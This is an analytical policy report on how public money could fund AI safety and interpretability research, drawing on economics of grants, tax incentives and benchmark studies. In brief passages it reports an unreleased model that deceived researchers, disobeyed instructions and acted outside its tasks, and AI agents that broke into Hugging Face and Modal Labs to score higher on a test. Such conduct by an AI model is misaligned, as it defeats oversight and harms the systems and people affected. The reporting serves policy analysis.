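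The credit-scoring company FICO organised the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and several universities. FICO supplied anonymised records of about 10,000 people who had applied to borrow against their homes, and entrants had to predict who would repay. The organisers expected them to build an opaque model and then explain it.

Rudin's team decided that the problem did not need an opaque model. It sorted the information about each applicant into ten groups, such as past delinquency, and built a small model for each. A final model combined their scores, and a loan officer could see how each group affected the result. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and Joanna Radin report that deep neural networks and classical statistical models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on these data, a gap that could be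 due to chance differences in the sample.

The top prize went to a team from IBM, whose method also produced short rules that people could read. FICO gave Rudin's team a separate recognition award. The contest is good evidence that an opaque model was unnecessary for this dataset, but we can infer little about other problems from a single dataset with a few dozen columns.

Rudin acknowledges that building a transparent model can take considerable computing power and knowledge of the subject, and that companies can profit from keeping a formula secret. A lender may therefore lose no accuracy by switching to a transparent model, while the vendor loses a product it could sell. An incentive for transparent lending models would need to compensate for labour and lost secrecy, since there may be no loss of performance.

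The argument is much weaker for large neural networks. The number of missed payments means something on its own, but a single pixel or fragment of a word means very little. A network has to construct its own features from millions of these pieces, because nobody can prepare those features by hand. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of pictures they have already seen. These were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks at identifying bird species, but that task is far narrower than what a language model does.

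In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested the trade-off between how capable a language model is and how easy it is to understand. They forced most of a model's weights to zero, leaving each neuron with only a few connections. The parts of the model responsible for simple tasks became easier to understand, but the model became less capable. Larger models offered a better combination of the two. However, the researchers had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and frontier models are thousands of times larger.

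Researchers can also study an ordinary model after training without altering it or its performance, but this gives them only an incomplete understanding. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2025 projection by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years. Rudin's claim that transparency does not reduce accuracy is therefore unproven for frontier models, and the methods that build transparency in from the start appear to reduce capability.

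### Weeks on the calendar

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned follow-up to GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, the new model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

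Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the delayed model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so customers got a newer model within weeks of the original release date, although it is unclear how much of that time OpenAI spent fixing the problems in 6.1. Some of the delay was ordinary quality control, because customers do not want an agent that deceives them or uses their apps without permission.

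Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks came at an earlier stage, before pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The main purpose was to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff from capability to safety work, Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

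Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reported an AI Futures Project projection that the wait would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Both assessments can be right, because rivals keep working while Anthropic waits.

To persuade a company to accept such a delay, a funder would have to compensate it for six weeks of lost commercial advantage, even though AI progress as a whole would slow by only days. There is no public estimate of what those six weeks are worth.

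The true delay may also be shorter than six weeks. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Outsiders would need to see the company's earlier training schedule to know.

Rules that affect every new model cause more delay than a single postponement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of making companies wait before using each new AI model for their own AI research. A 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay stays fairly small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable.

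Moving chips away from capability research causes a longer delay. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. In Gan's separate model, halving capability research causes a delay of about four months. All of these figures depend on assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development. All except Gan's came from the AI Futures Project's staff or model, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

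### When safety work saves time

Skipping safety work can also slow development. In July 2026, AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, set out plans to secure its research environments and monitor its models' reasoning more widely. Doing enough of this work earlier might have avoided the pause, but it is unclear how much time that would have saved.

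A medical example shows more clearly how understanding a model can reveal a fault. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them, so a system that sent them home could have killed them.

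The researchers feared that the neural network had learned the same rule, along with others they could not see, so they chose a less accurate but more transparent model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) later presented a model that showed the effect of each factor separately and was about as accurate as the best opaque methods. Doctors could find the asthma rule and remove it. The case is strong evidence that opacity can keep an accurate model out of use, but weaker evidence about speed, because the later study used old records and did not test whether a transparent model would reach hospitals sooner.

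The Federation of American Scientists expects interpretability to help developers of language models correct outdated facts, remove memorised secrets and block attempts to get past safeguards. Current methods for the first two often damage a model's other abilities, and a better understanding of its internals might reduce that damage. The Federation's memo gives no measured case of interpretability leading to an earlier product release.

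Preference training is the best candidate for safety work that sped up a product. Alignment researchers did much to develop it, and OpenAI used a closely related method to turn its language models into ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. In the 2022 comparison with GPT-3, people preferred a model trained this way even though it had less than a hundredth as many parameters. A company would willingly pay for research that improves its product this much, so the example supports doing safety research but is a weak argument for subsidising it.

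## Does public money buy extra safety research, or relabelled work and higher pay?

A subsidy can fail to increase safety research even if every dollar reaches a company's research department. The company may relabel other work as safety research, or raise the pay of safety researchers who would have done the same work for less.

### When one project is both

It can be hard to classify a project as safety research. In training on human preferences, for example, a rater might compare two answers to a medical question, one that is accurate and warns about a dangerous dose, and another that is muddled and omits the warning. If the rater picks the first, that choice reflects a preference for both safety and competence, so nobody can say how much of the resulting training was safety research.

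Some researchers call this safety research because it makes a model easier to direct, which is different from making it cleverer. A clever system pursuing the wrong goal would still be dangerous. Others reply that people prefer clever answers, so training a model to please them makes it more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) present both arguments in *Safetywashing* and conclude that such reasoning is a poor guide to which research is distinct from capability work, so they measure the overlap instead.

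"Safetywashing" means presenting capability progress as safety progress. One proposed cause is that researchers applying for grants describe ordinary capability work in terms of safety to appeal to funders.

### The safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and reading. They put the scores on a common scale and used the weighted combination on which the models differed most as each model's capability score. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation in the scores.

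They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and the researchers treated any correlation below 0.4 as low.

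| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgments | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
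| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, tracked general capability closely. A funder who paid for higher TruthfulQA scores would mostly reward companies for building stronger models, which they already want to do. If stronger models tend to do worse on a benchmark, a company that improves its score while its models grow more capable has probably done some real safety work.

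Safety training cannot explain most of the correlation, even though companies that can afford large models may also do more safety training, which could raise their scores. Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, and the correlation was still 0.64 for MT-Bench and 0.70 for TruthfulQA.

Sometimes the scoring formula decides whether a benchmark measures safety at all. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two averages, and lower is better:

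Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p).

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A stronger model that is right 90 percent of the time but always states 100 percent confidence scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The stronger model gets the better (lower) score even though it overstates its confidence. Among chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure based on the first term alone correlated at 0.20.

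### Newer tests

Newer safety tests often measure what models do as well as what they know, and their scores seem less correlated with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote on answers. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

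Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the sample to 40 models, so it depends heavily on which models are included.

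Another problem with the newer tests is that they give conflicting results about which models are safe. Of 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B scored best on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent completes harmful tasks, but worst at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, and Llama-3.1-8B was one of the weakest models in the group, so incompetence may have helped its score.

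*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found the same disagreement across 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label did not. The safety benchmarks may still be sound, because a concept such as fairness can have several parts. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published with the UK AI Security Institute, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint, that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily. The two studies may differ because they cover different tests. Either way, a funder has to check what a benchmark measures before paying for a better score on it.

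### How a funder could filter the work

A list of eligible topics is easy to administer, but it settles only the clear cases. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* describes a US tax proposal whose list includes alignment and human-AI collaboration. Preference training would qualify as alignment, and a good deal of product design could qualify as collaboration.

The same proposal would require companies to publish their findings, apart from security redactions, so outsiders could check the work. A company that relabelled valuable capability research as safety research would also have to reveal it to rivals, which is a strong reason not to relabel it. The requirement is a weaker deterrent when the relabelled work is too ordinary to be worth keeping secret.

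Arbel regards classification as the most serious objection to safety subsidies. To deal with it, he and his co-author Mirit Eyal designed audits and attestation, in which an outside body vouches for the work. But Arbel doubts that companies would cheat much, because they already have every reason to invest in capabilities, and an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would gain them little and could damage their reputation. This is a good answer to the fear that the subsidy will pay for more capability research, but it is weak against relabelling, since a company can run the same projects as before and describe some of them differently on a form. Auditors would also have to read the research itself, because Ren and colleagues found that people often call work safety research just because a safety team produced it.

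A funder can avoid judging projects by paying for measured results, but companies may then find cheap ways to score well. R-Judge asks a model to label 571 records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7 percent of them are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7 percent of the time, which gives

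F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69.

Wang and colleagues found that this program scored higher than five of 21 real models, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. Averaging the accuracy on safe records with the accuracy on unsafe records solves this particular problem, because the program then scores only 0.5.

Severity is harder to account for. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79 percent score safety only as pass or fail. A company paid per pass would earn as much for preventing a rude answer as for preventing help with a pathogen. Funders would probably also have to run the tests themselves. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that frontier developers consistently report results on capability benchmarks but leave most safety benchmarks blank.

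The best way to avoid paying for capability gains is to test the same model with and without the new safety technique. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often abandoned such comparisons once a benchmark became popular. But a funder can enforce the comparison by writing it into the contract and refusing to pay without it. This works for techniques that change a model's behaviour, but it cannot measure the value of a theory or of a discovery about a model's internals.

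### What Chinese firms relabelled

The best evidence on relabelling comes from manufacturers in China. The InnoCom programme cuts a company's profit tax to 15 percent if it spends enough on research and meets some other conditions. The standard rate has been 25 percent since 2008. From that year, large firms had to spend at least 3 percent of sales on research, medium ones 4 percent and small ones 6 percent, so a firm just below its threshold could save a lot of tax by reporting slightly more research.

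*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Many firms reported research spending just above the threshold that qualified firms of their size for a tax cut, but they did not cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. The researchers used firms further from the threshold to estimate how spending would have been distributed without the tax cut. By this comparison, among firms near the threshold, the programme raised reported research spending in 2011 by 25 percent for large firms, 17 percent for medium firms and 10 percent for small firms.

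Relabelling was visible in the accounts. Chinese firms record research under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries and business travel. At the threshold, the non-research expenses suddenly dropped. At large firms, they fell by 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research those firms needed to qualify.

Chen and colleagues built a model to separate real from relabelled research, in which each firm chooses how much of each to report, and fitted it to the data on large firms. They estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of the research reported by participating firms. The share ranged from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth. Real research still rose by 16.4 percent at the median participating firm.

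The 24.2 percent is a share of all reported research, so relabelled work must make up a larger share of the growth. Suppose a firm's real research rises from 100 to 116.4. If 24.2 percent of what it reports is relabelled, it reports about 154, an apparent rise of 54 percent, which is more than three times the real increase. This example combines an average with a median, so it is only a rough guide.

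Some of the drop in office expenses may have been genuine, because firms could have cut those costs to pay for research. Chen and colleagues reran the model assuming that a quarter of the drop was genuine, and most of their estimates barely changed.

They also compared InnoCom with an ordinary tax credit for research above a baseline. If firms report honestly, the credit is much cheaper for each unit of real research it adds. Relabelling raises its cost by a factor of

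1 + r/(1 − r) × R/ΔR,

where r is the relabelled share of reported research, R is the firm's real research and ΔR is the increase that the credit caused. If r is 24 percent and real research rises by 5 percent, R/ΔR is 21 and the factor is about 7.6. The cost rises so much because the firm can relabel in proportion to all its research, while the treasury gains only the small increase. In their simulations, the credit became more expensive than InnoCom once firms relabelled more than about 14 percent.

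InnoCom does better in that comparison because the tax office closely audits a limited number of applicants, whereas under a general credit it has to watch every firm. There are few frontier developers, so close audits are feasible, but auditors would find it harder to know what to look for. Chen and colleagues could see office costs falling as reported research rose. Safety and capability researchers, however, have similar salaries and use the same chips, so relabelling one kind of research as the other might leave no trace in the accounts.

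### Paying more for the same people

Even if a subsidy goes only to work correctly classified as safety research, it can end up as higher pay. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers earn $500,000 each and a government adds $100 million to the $500 million that employers already spend on them. If nobody else can do the work, pay rises to $600,000 and the country gets no extra research. If pay rises to $550,000 and draws more people into the field, the 20 percent increase in spending adds about 9 percent more researchers.

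Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that US government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists grows slowly when pay rises. He concluded that conventional estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50 percent too high. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), his data covered 1968 to 1994, and pay rose for groups such as aeronautical and electrical engineers. Civil and mining engineers, who did little defence work, did not get the increase. A computer company without government money still had to pay its electrical engineers more, which left it less to spend on its own research.

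Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They used data on 26 industries in rich countries and on French firms to study changes in defence budgets, which often follow wars and elections rather than an industry's prospects. A 10 percent rise in government-funded research led to 4.3 percent more privately funded research. In the published version (2025), the figure is 5 to 6 percent. The number of research staff rose, and wages increased only a little.

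Both findings can be true, because an industry can hire from other industries and from abroad, while a whole country cannot quickly find more scientists. AI safety is a tiny field that can recruit from a much larger one, so it can probably grow without higher pay absorbing most of the money. But the people best prepared to join it are already doing capability research.

### The cost of changing topic

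In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for narrow topics such as childhood brain tumours, typically $2 million to $3 million per topic. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30 percent, much more than the agency's common grants paid.

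Money mattered less than how close the topic was to a scientist's previous work. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the closest 1 percent had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists who won the grants published more than similar applicants who lost, and their papers were closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. In the journal version, Myers adds that targeted grants may still be worth their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists.

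The $4 million figure is probably too high for AI. A biologist may need a new laboratory and years of new expertise to change topic, while a capability researcher who moves to safety can keep the same programming tools and often the same employer. But if closeness to a researcher's current work matters as much in AI as it does in medicine, a safety subsidy will mostly attract capability researchers. Recruiting neuroscientists to interpretability would not take anyone away from capability research, but it would probably cost more.

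### What capability research would lose

Anthropic gained safety researchers quickly by moving more than 100 of its staff from capability to safety work, but this added no researchers to the AI industry as a whole.

A rough calculation suggests that moving computing power to safety would slow other research only modestly. If every frontier developer devoted 6 percent of its research computing to safety, as Anthropic did in one week of July 2026, and then doubled that share, the computing left for other research would fall from 94 to 88 percent of the total. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so it would slow by about 3 percent. His arrival formula, which allows for the growing stock of chips, then gives a race of 18.37 months instead of 18, a delay of about 11 days. The calculation leaves out staff moves, and losing experienced researchers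 could slow a developer more than losing the chips.

Extra safety research does not have to reduce capability research if the supply of researchers grows. Romer argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001) that US policy had subsidised companies' demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them. Applying his argument to AI safety would mean paying for doctoral places and teaching posts as well as research. Students would also need to believe the jobs will still exist when they graduate. Visas for foreign researchers increase a country's supply faster, but partly by reducing supply elsewhere.

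Funders could also pay people from outside AI to retrain. In 2019, Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Such a grant would cost more per recruit than hiring from a capability team, but it would add a researcher to the field. None of this would help much within a year or two, so a large subsidy introduced now would draw mainly on people already working in AI.

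Chips raise a similar problem, because if manufacturers cannot produce more of them, a government that buys chips for safety research takes them from other buyers. How much this matters depends on the kind of research. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* describes the view that theory and small, old models such as GPT-2 are enough for much of the important work. If that view is right, safety research can expand without taking many chips from frontier developers. But testing the newest models for deception requires access to them and enough computing power to run them.

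AI systems may ease the shortage of safety researchers. Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development in 2026, according to 凤凰网. If such systems can do a safety researcher's job, a funder can expand the workforce by buying computing power instead of waiting for universities to train more people. But the same systems can also do capability research, so safety and capability teams would compete for chips more than they do now.

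## What have research grants achieved?

Economists have strong evidence that research grants to small companies and university scientists have produced innovation that would not have happened otherwise. There appears to be no comparable evidence for AI safety grants, although the largest is now $160 million.

### From call to award

The Alignment Project's first round is a typical example. It opened on July 30, 2025, and closed on September 10, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff scored them on qualities such as relevance, feasibility and team strength, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants worked with the institute on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. The institute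 announced 60 winners in February 2026, about five months after the deadline.

Selection takes time from researchers as well as funders. If each of the 800 applications took one person two weeks, they required about 30 years of work in total, and most did not receive a grant.

Oversight after the award varies. The US Department of Energy has paid small companies $150,000 in a lump sum without monitoring how they spent it. Its only control was that a company had to show progress before it could apply for a second grant of up to $1 million.

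Grants suit exploratory work because the funder doesn't have to define success in advance, as a prize sponsor must. One Alignment Project grant went to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who study incentives and information. Among other questions, they are studying when an AI system should deliberately forget what it has learned, and it would be hard to write prize criteria for that. A grant can also pay for a useful negative result, such as a proof that a promising safeguard cannot work.

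The US Air Force has tested how narrowly a funder should define the work it funds. It used to invite companies to solve narrow problems, such as replacing the silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, the economist Sabrina Howell's NBER overview of her research, reports that winning an open competition made a company more likely to sell its technology to the military, raise venture capital and obtain patents. Winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes.

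The open competitions attracted different companies, which explains part of the gap. But the open awards also did more for companies that had entered both kinds of competition. A safety funder that publishes a detailed list of the projects it wants may therefore miss the best ideas, though companies selling to the military are very different from academics studying alignment.

### Small grants to energy companies

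The effect of a grant is hard to measure because the winners were usually stronger than the rejected applicants to begin with. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, avoided this problem using data from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives US government grants to small companies.

Department of Energy officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win. A separate office then set the number of awards, which averaged 1.7 per competition, for about ten applicants. Whether the company in second place got a grant therefore depended largely on that office's budget. Howell compared companies just above the cut-off with those just below it, which is close to a random experiment. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an earlier version of the paper, describes data on 7,436 companies, with rankings from 1995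 onwards.

The $150,000 grant raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52 to 63 percent. At that rate, a hundred grants would cost $15 million and lead to nine more companies getting venture capital, or about $1.7 million in grants for each additional company.

In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report for the department, Howell (2019) used census data to follow the companies' growth.

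| Outcome | First grant (up to $150,000) | Second grant (up to $1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by later citations | About 250% more | About 100% more |
| Employees | 19% more | No clear effect |
| Total payroll | 29% more | No clear effect |
| Revenue | 15% more | No clear effect |
| Average wage | 11% more | No clear effect |

The second grant was almost seven times as large as the first but achieved less, even though the method was biased in its favour. There were too few applicants to use the cut-off, so Howell had to compare all winners with all losers. One reason for the weak result is that the department had fewer investor-backed companies to choose from. Nearly 40 percent of first-stage winners never applied for the second grant, and a disproportionate number of them already had venture capital.

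Companies used some of the first grant to raise wages. Howell and J. David Brown think that companies short of cash had paid early employees less in exchange for higher pay later, and used the grant to give them the agreed raises.

A small grant might attract investors because they treat it as a sign that experts approve of the company, or because the company uses the money to show that its technology works. Howell's data support the second explanation. The officials' rankings did not predict which companies would succeed, so an investor would learn little from the government's choice. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that wanted to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a grant in May 2011 to test prototypes. It raised $1.6 million from investors that November, and its chief executive credited the tests. Santoleri et al. used the same method on a European programme and also found that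 the money mattered. Companies that received only an official mark of quality did no better afterwards.

### When grants replace private money

The energy grants did not displace private investment on average, but they did much less for companies that had already won several. Each earlier award reduced the effect on patents by about 20 percent. Howell concludes that public money seems to replace private spending among larger companies that win many grants.

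A frontier developer that spends billions of dollars a quarter resembles those frequent winners, so a grant for research it already wanted to do would probably save it money and change little else. A new nonprofit or a university group that cannot afford computing power is more like the young companies that benefited most. The comparison has limits, because many of the energy companies could replace the grant with private investment once they had a working prototype, while a group working on alignment theory may have nothing to sell and need another grant.

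Howell's study provides little evidence about benefits to other companies. In the 2014 version, she found no effect on citations of the winners' patents and took this as a sign that little knowledge had spread. Cohen et al. (2026) are more optimistic, writing in *America's Seed Fund* that the department's awards can stimulate complementary innovation at other firms.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured such benefits for medical research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores grant applications and funds them in order of score until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good. If ten applications in one area of cancer research fall near the cutoff, five should be funded on average. If seven are funded, the area gets two extra grants for reasons that have little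 to do with its scientific promise.

Azoulay and colleagues compared areas that had windfalls with areas that had shortfalls, then traced grants to scientific articles and to the company patents that cited those articles. They also counted patents on related subjects that did not cite NIH research. The total rose by 2.7 patents for every additional $10 million, or roughly one patent for every two or three grants, so public projects did not merely replace company projects.

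Half of the patents linked to NIH grants concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant for. This is good evidence that public research helps private innovation in ways nobody planned. If safety research spreads as widely, some of it will help make models more capable. That would help address the worry about slowing innovation, but funders could be less certain that their money improves safety.

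### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The US military agency DARPA made the best-documented attempt to pay for explainability research. It called for proposals in 2016, and its explainable AI programme ran from May 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the intended users as people who have to decide whether to trust a computer's recommendation, such as intelligence analysts.

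Eleven teams built explainable AI systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The awards differed greatly in size. A team led by Charles River Analytics had a four-year contract worth nearly $8 million, while Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017) reports a four-year award of $808,450 for work on how people reason about explanations.

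The Charles River team looked for familiar concepts inside a neural network, then added or removed each one to see how the network's output changed. The team used the results to build a model of causes and effects, which software turned into a short narrative for the user.

DARPA wanted to know whether such explanations helped people. The Naval Research Laboratory, which ran the evaluation, had teams test people under four conditions: with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. The teams measured whether people were satisfied, whether they understood the system, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

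About 12,700 people took part, roughly 10,800 of them without supervision, on sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, the programme's manager, summarises the results. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their work only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. Reading an explanation could also take so much effort that people did worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong.

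This makes user satisfaction a poor basis for paying incentives. A company could earn high ratings for explanations that don't improve any decisions.

One of the better results came from radiology, where researchers at Rutgers University worked with GE Healthcare on a system that looks for collapsed lungs in medical images and explains its answer by showing similar images it has learned from. Radiologists predicted the system's answer better than they predicted whether the patient had a collapsed lung. They had learned how the system behaves, which should help them notice its mistakes, but the result doesn't show that they made better diagnoses.

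The programme also produced evidence against its starting assumption. Gunning and Aha wrote that accuracy and explainability seemed to be in tension, and illustrated this with the kind of chart that Rudin criticises. They called it "notional", meaning that it did not plot real measurements. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, then used an explanation technique to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right parts of a picture. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft.

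Other parts of the plan failed. The psychology team was supposed to build a computer model of how people understand explanations, but produced only descriptive ones. DARPA also gave up on testing all the systems on the same few problems, which let the teams explore more widely but made their results harder to compare. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), by members of one team, says that developing reasonable quantitative measures of whether an explanation helped was a major challenge.

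The programme's clearest influence was on other researchers. According to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the abbreviation "XAI" dates from 2004 but became popular after DARPA published its plans. The teams produced a public collection of software, and Carnegie Mellon researchers applied their tools in a separate intelligence-agency programme on sabotaged AI models. In 2020, a person using one of these tools detected such models better than the automated systems of the time did. There is much less evidence of use outside research. GE Healthcare's involvement in a joint study shows commercial interest, but such a study is still far from a product in hospitals.

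It is also unclear how much of the field's growth DARPA caused. Researchers had already published well-known explanation methods by 2016, and European data protection law was drawing attention to a "right to explanation". DARPA tested the explanations well by comparing people who saw them with people who did not, but nobody could compare the field with DARPA's money to the field without it.

### Federal money for interpretability

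The Federation of American Scientists makes three proposals for using US government money and purchasing to speed up interpretability research.

The memo's first proposal is to make interpretability a strategic priority in the national plan for AI research. The White House budget office could then tell agencies to follow the plan. Agencies such as DARPA and the National Science Foundation would ask Congress for money, which they could hand out only after Congress approved it. The memo gives no amount. According to the memo, the government's 2023 research plan listed many of the same problems as the 2019 one, so a place in the plan probably achieves little unless Congress provides the money.

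The second is a set of research agreements between agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups. Government specialists would help look for weaknesses that matter to national security, and interpretability researchers would try to find the cause inside the model and fix it. This would give researchers a concrete problem and access to expertise they lack, and help show whether interpretability can fix faults in practice.

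Under the third, agencies buying AI for high-stakes uses would favour interpretable systems by counting poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. For example, if an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $11 million, adding $2 million to the opaque system's price for the risk of hidden faults would make the interpretable one cheaper overall.

Choosing the $2 million is difficult because an agency would need a way to rank systems by how well people understand them, and the memo acknowledges that standard measures may be premature. The first two proposals can start without such a ranking and might help produce one, so they should come first.

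Small awards might not need a new programme. The Small Business Innovation Research scheme paid out about $2.5 billion in 2017, and 11 federal agencies had to set aside 3.2 percent of their outside research budgets for it. An agency could fund interpretability start-ups through an open competition like the Air Force's.

### Who pays for safety research now

Several large programmes for AI safety research began or expanded in 2025 and 2026. In the biggest grant, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that does alignment research. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and how much computing power the group needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to July, a month after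 Resolution's founding.

ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, has backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. ARIA's *Funded projects* outlines a method in which mathematicians develop a precise language for describing an environment and defining safe behaviour in it. An AI controller must then come with a proof, which a computer can check, that it meets the safety requirements. The programme now aims to have large numbers of AI agents model and verify critical systems.

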